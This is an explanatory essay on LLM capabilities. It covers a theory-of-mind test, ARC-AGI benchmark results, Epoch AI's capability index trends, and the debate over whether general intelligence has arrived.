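It can be hard to locate the unevenness in a model's abilities, as one psychology test shows. In one version, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the reader has to say what she thinks is in it. GPT-3.5 correctly answered chocolate. When Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, the model often gave the same answer, although she could now see the popcorn. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reports a later finding that models made far fewer such errors when the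 text explained what someone can see through a transparent bag. Apparently, the model could follow what a character believes but failed to connect transparency with seeing. Keller and Eisenmann conclude that it is too early either to dismiss the idea that LLMs understand or to ignore how they differ from people.

### Whether understanding brings the rest

The best evidence that understanding language is not enough comes from the methods that closed the gap. Chollet's post reports that GPT-4o scored 5% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024 and that o3, another OpenAI model, scored 76% at the end of that year. Models had not become much better at understanding English in those few months. The main difference was that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o3 to reason at length before answering. In this kind of training, a model writes out its reasoning on problems with checkable answers, such as sums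 or programs, and the kinds of reasoning that lead to right answers become more likely. o3 had also trained on ARC-AGI-1's public examples and used a lot of computing power on each puzzle, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning training. Even so, most of the improvement came from a change that had little to do with reading comprehension.

Understanding some English sentences, such as the one about Marta's picnic, requires reasoning, so one could reply that GPT-4o did not fully understand English either. This reply is much less plausible for ARC-AGI-3, whose games contain no instructions to read. A person can understand English perfectly and still be bad at an unfamiliar game.

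*Language Models Model Language* (2025) reaches a similar view from linguistics, arguing that LLMs are imperfect tools because they "*only* model language", not because they fail to model it. On this account, modeling language better would not by itself make an LLM better at operating a computer, and developers would have to add something else. This fits what developers did between 2023 and 2026, though many of the additions worked only because the models could already follow written instructions.

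Both explanations are probably right, but for different years. The models that passed SuperGLUE in 2020 had trained for the test and relied partly on shortcuts, so their failure at other tasks is weak evidence against the sufficiency claim. By 2024, models could follow long conversations and answer questions about almost any text, but they failed at unfamiliar puzzles and long tasks. These failures are much better evidence against the claim, unless one defines understanding a language to include everything the models lacked.

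### Whether progress was steady

A single benchmark measures the pace of progress poorly, because scores stay near zero while a test is too hard and near 100% once it is too easy. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. A model ranks high if it does well on tests where most other models do badly. Epoch's best scores were 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

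The frontier therefore rose by about 16 points in the 21 months before o1's release and by about 25 in the 21 months after it. On this measure, progress has been steady apart from one acceleration. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that growth became about 90% faster in April 2024 and then ran at about 15 points a year. A September 2026 update puts growth at 14 points a year since September 2024.

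The new methods are a likely cause of that change. Keller and Eisenmann write that recent advances came from new kinds of fine-tuning as well as from larger models and more data. Developers first trained models to follow instructions and to give answers that human raters preferred, and then added reinforcement learning on reasoning. The dates match only roughly, since OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, five months after Epoch's estimated turning point, but the match is close enough to cast doubt on the idea that scaling alone produced the curve.

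ARC-AGI-3 looks like an exception, because the best score rose from almost nothing to 63% in under six months. The jump is partly an effect of the percentage scale. The ratio of points earned to points missed was 0.005 for the best model in late March, 0.43 in late July and 1.68 in early September. It roughly tripled every month in both periods, so growth looks much steadier on this measure, though there are only three scores, from two companies. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns against doing arithmetic on benchmark scores to find speed-ups, and the same warning applies to finding steady growth this way. Nobody knows whether ten points on Epoch's index mean the same amount of ability at 130 as at 160.

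### Whether general intelligence has already arrived

Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues cited GPT-4.5's Turing test result as evidence of general intelligence. They argued that a machine doesn't have to be good at everything to be generally intelligent, since no person is, and that it doesn't need a body or goals of its own. A month after their article appeared, the best models scored 0.5% on the games in ARC-AGI-3. The low score was a problem for their claim under any definition of general intelligence that includes handling unfamiliar tasks, though the problem is smaller now that Astra has done well on the same games.

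The ARC Prize Foundation said in September 2026 that it was not claiming that Astra was an AGI, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who helped assess the Winograd schema results, disputed that it was. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) rejects both the claim that LLMs are already generally intelligent and the claim that they understand nothing. It says they have substantial understanding in limited domains but lack bodies, a stable internal state and the ability to keep learning.

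Much of the dispute is about how high to set the standard. In a spring 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. But the institute's definition required a system to outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Chen and his colleagues would say that hardly any human is generally intelligent by that standard. The institute thinks its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

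If general intelligence has to cover every cognitive task that people can do, the strongest objection to calling LLMs generally intelligent is that they don't keep learning. A new employee gets better at a job over a year, while an LLM's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it can use new information only if it is in the current text or in notes that software has saved for it. A person with severe amnesia, who can't form lasting memories, may still be highly intelligent, but couldn't learn a new profession, which is one of the tasks this definition includes.
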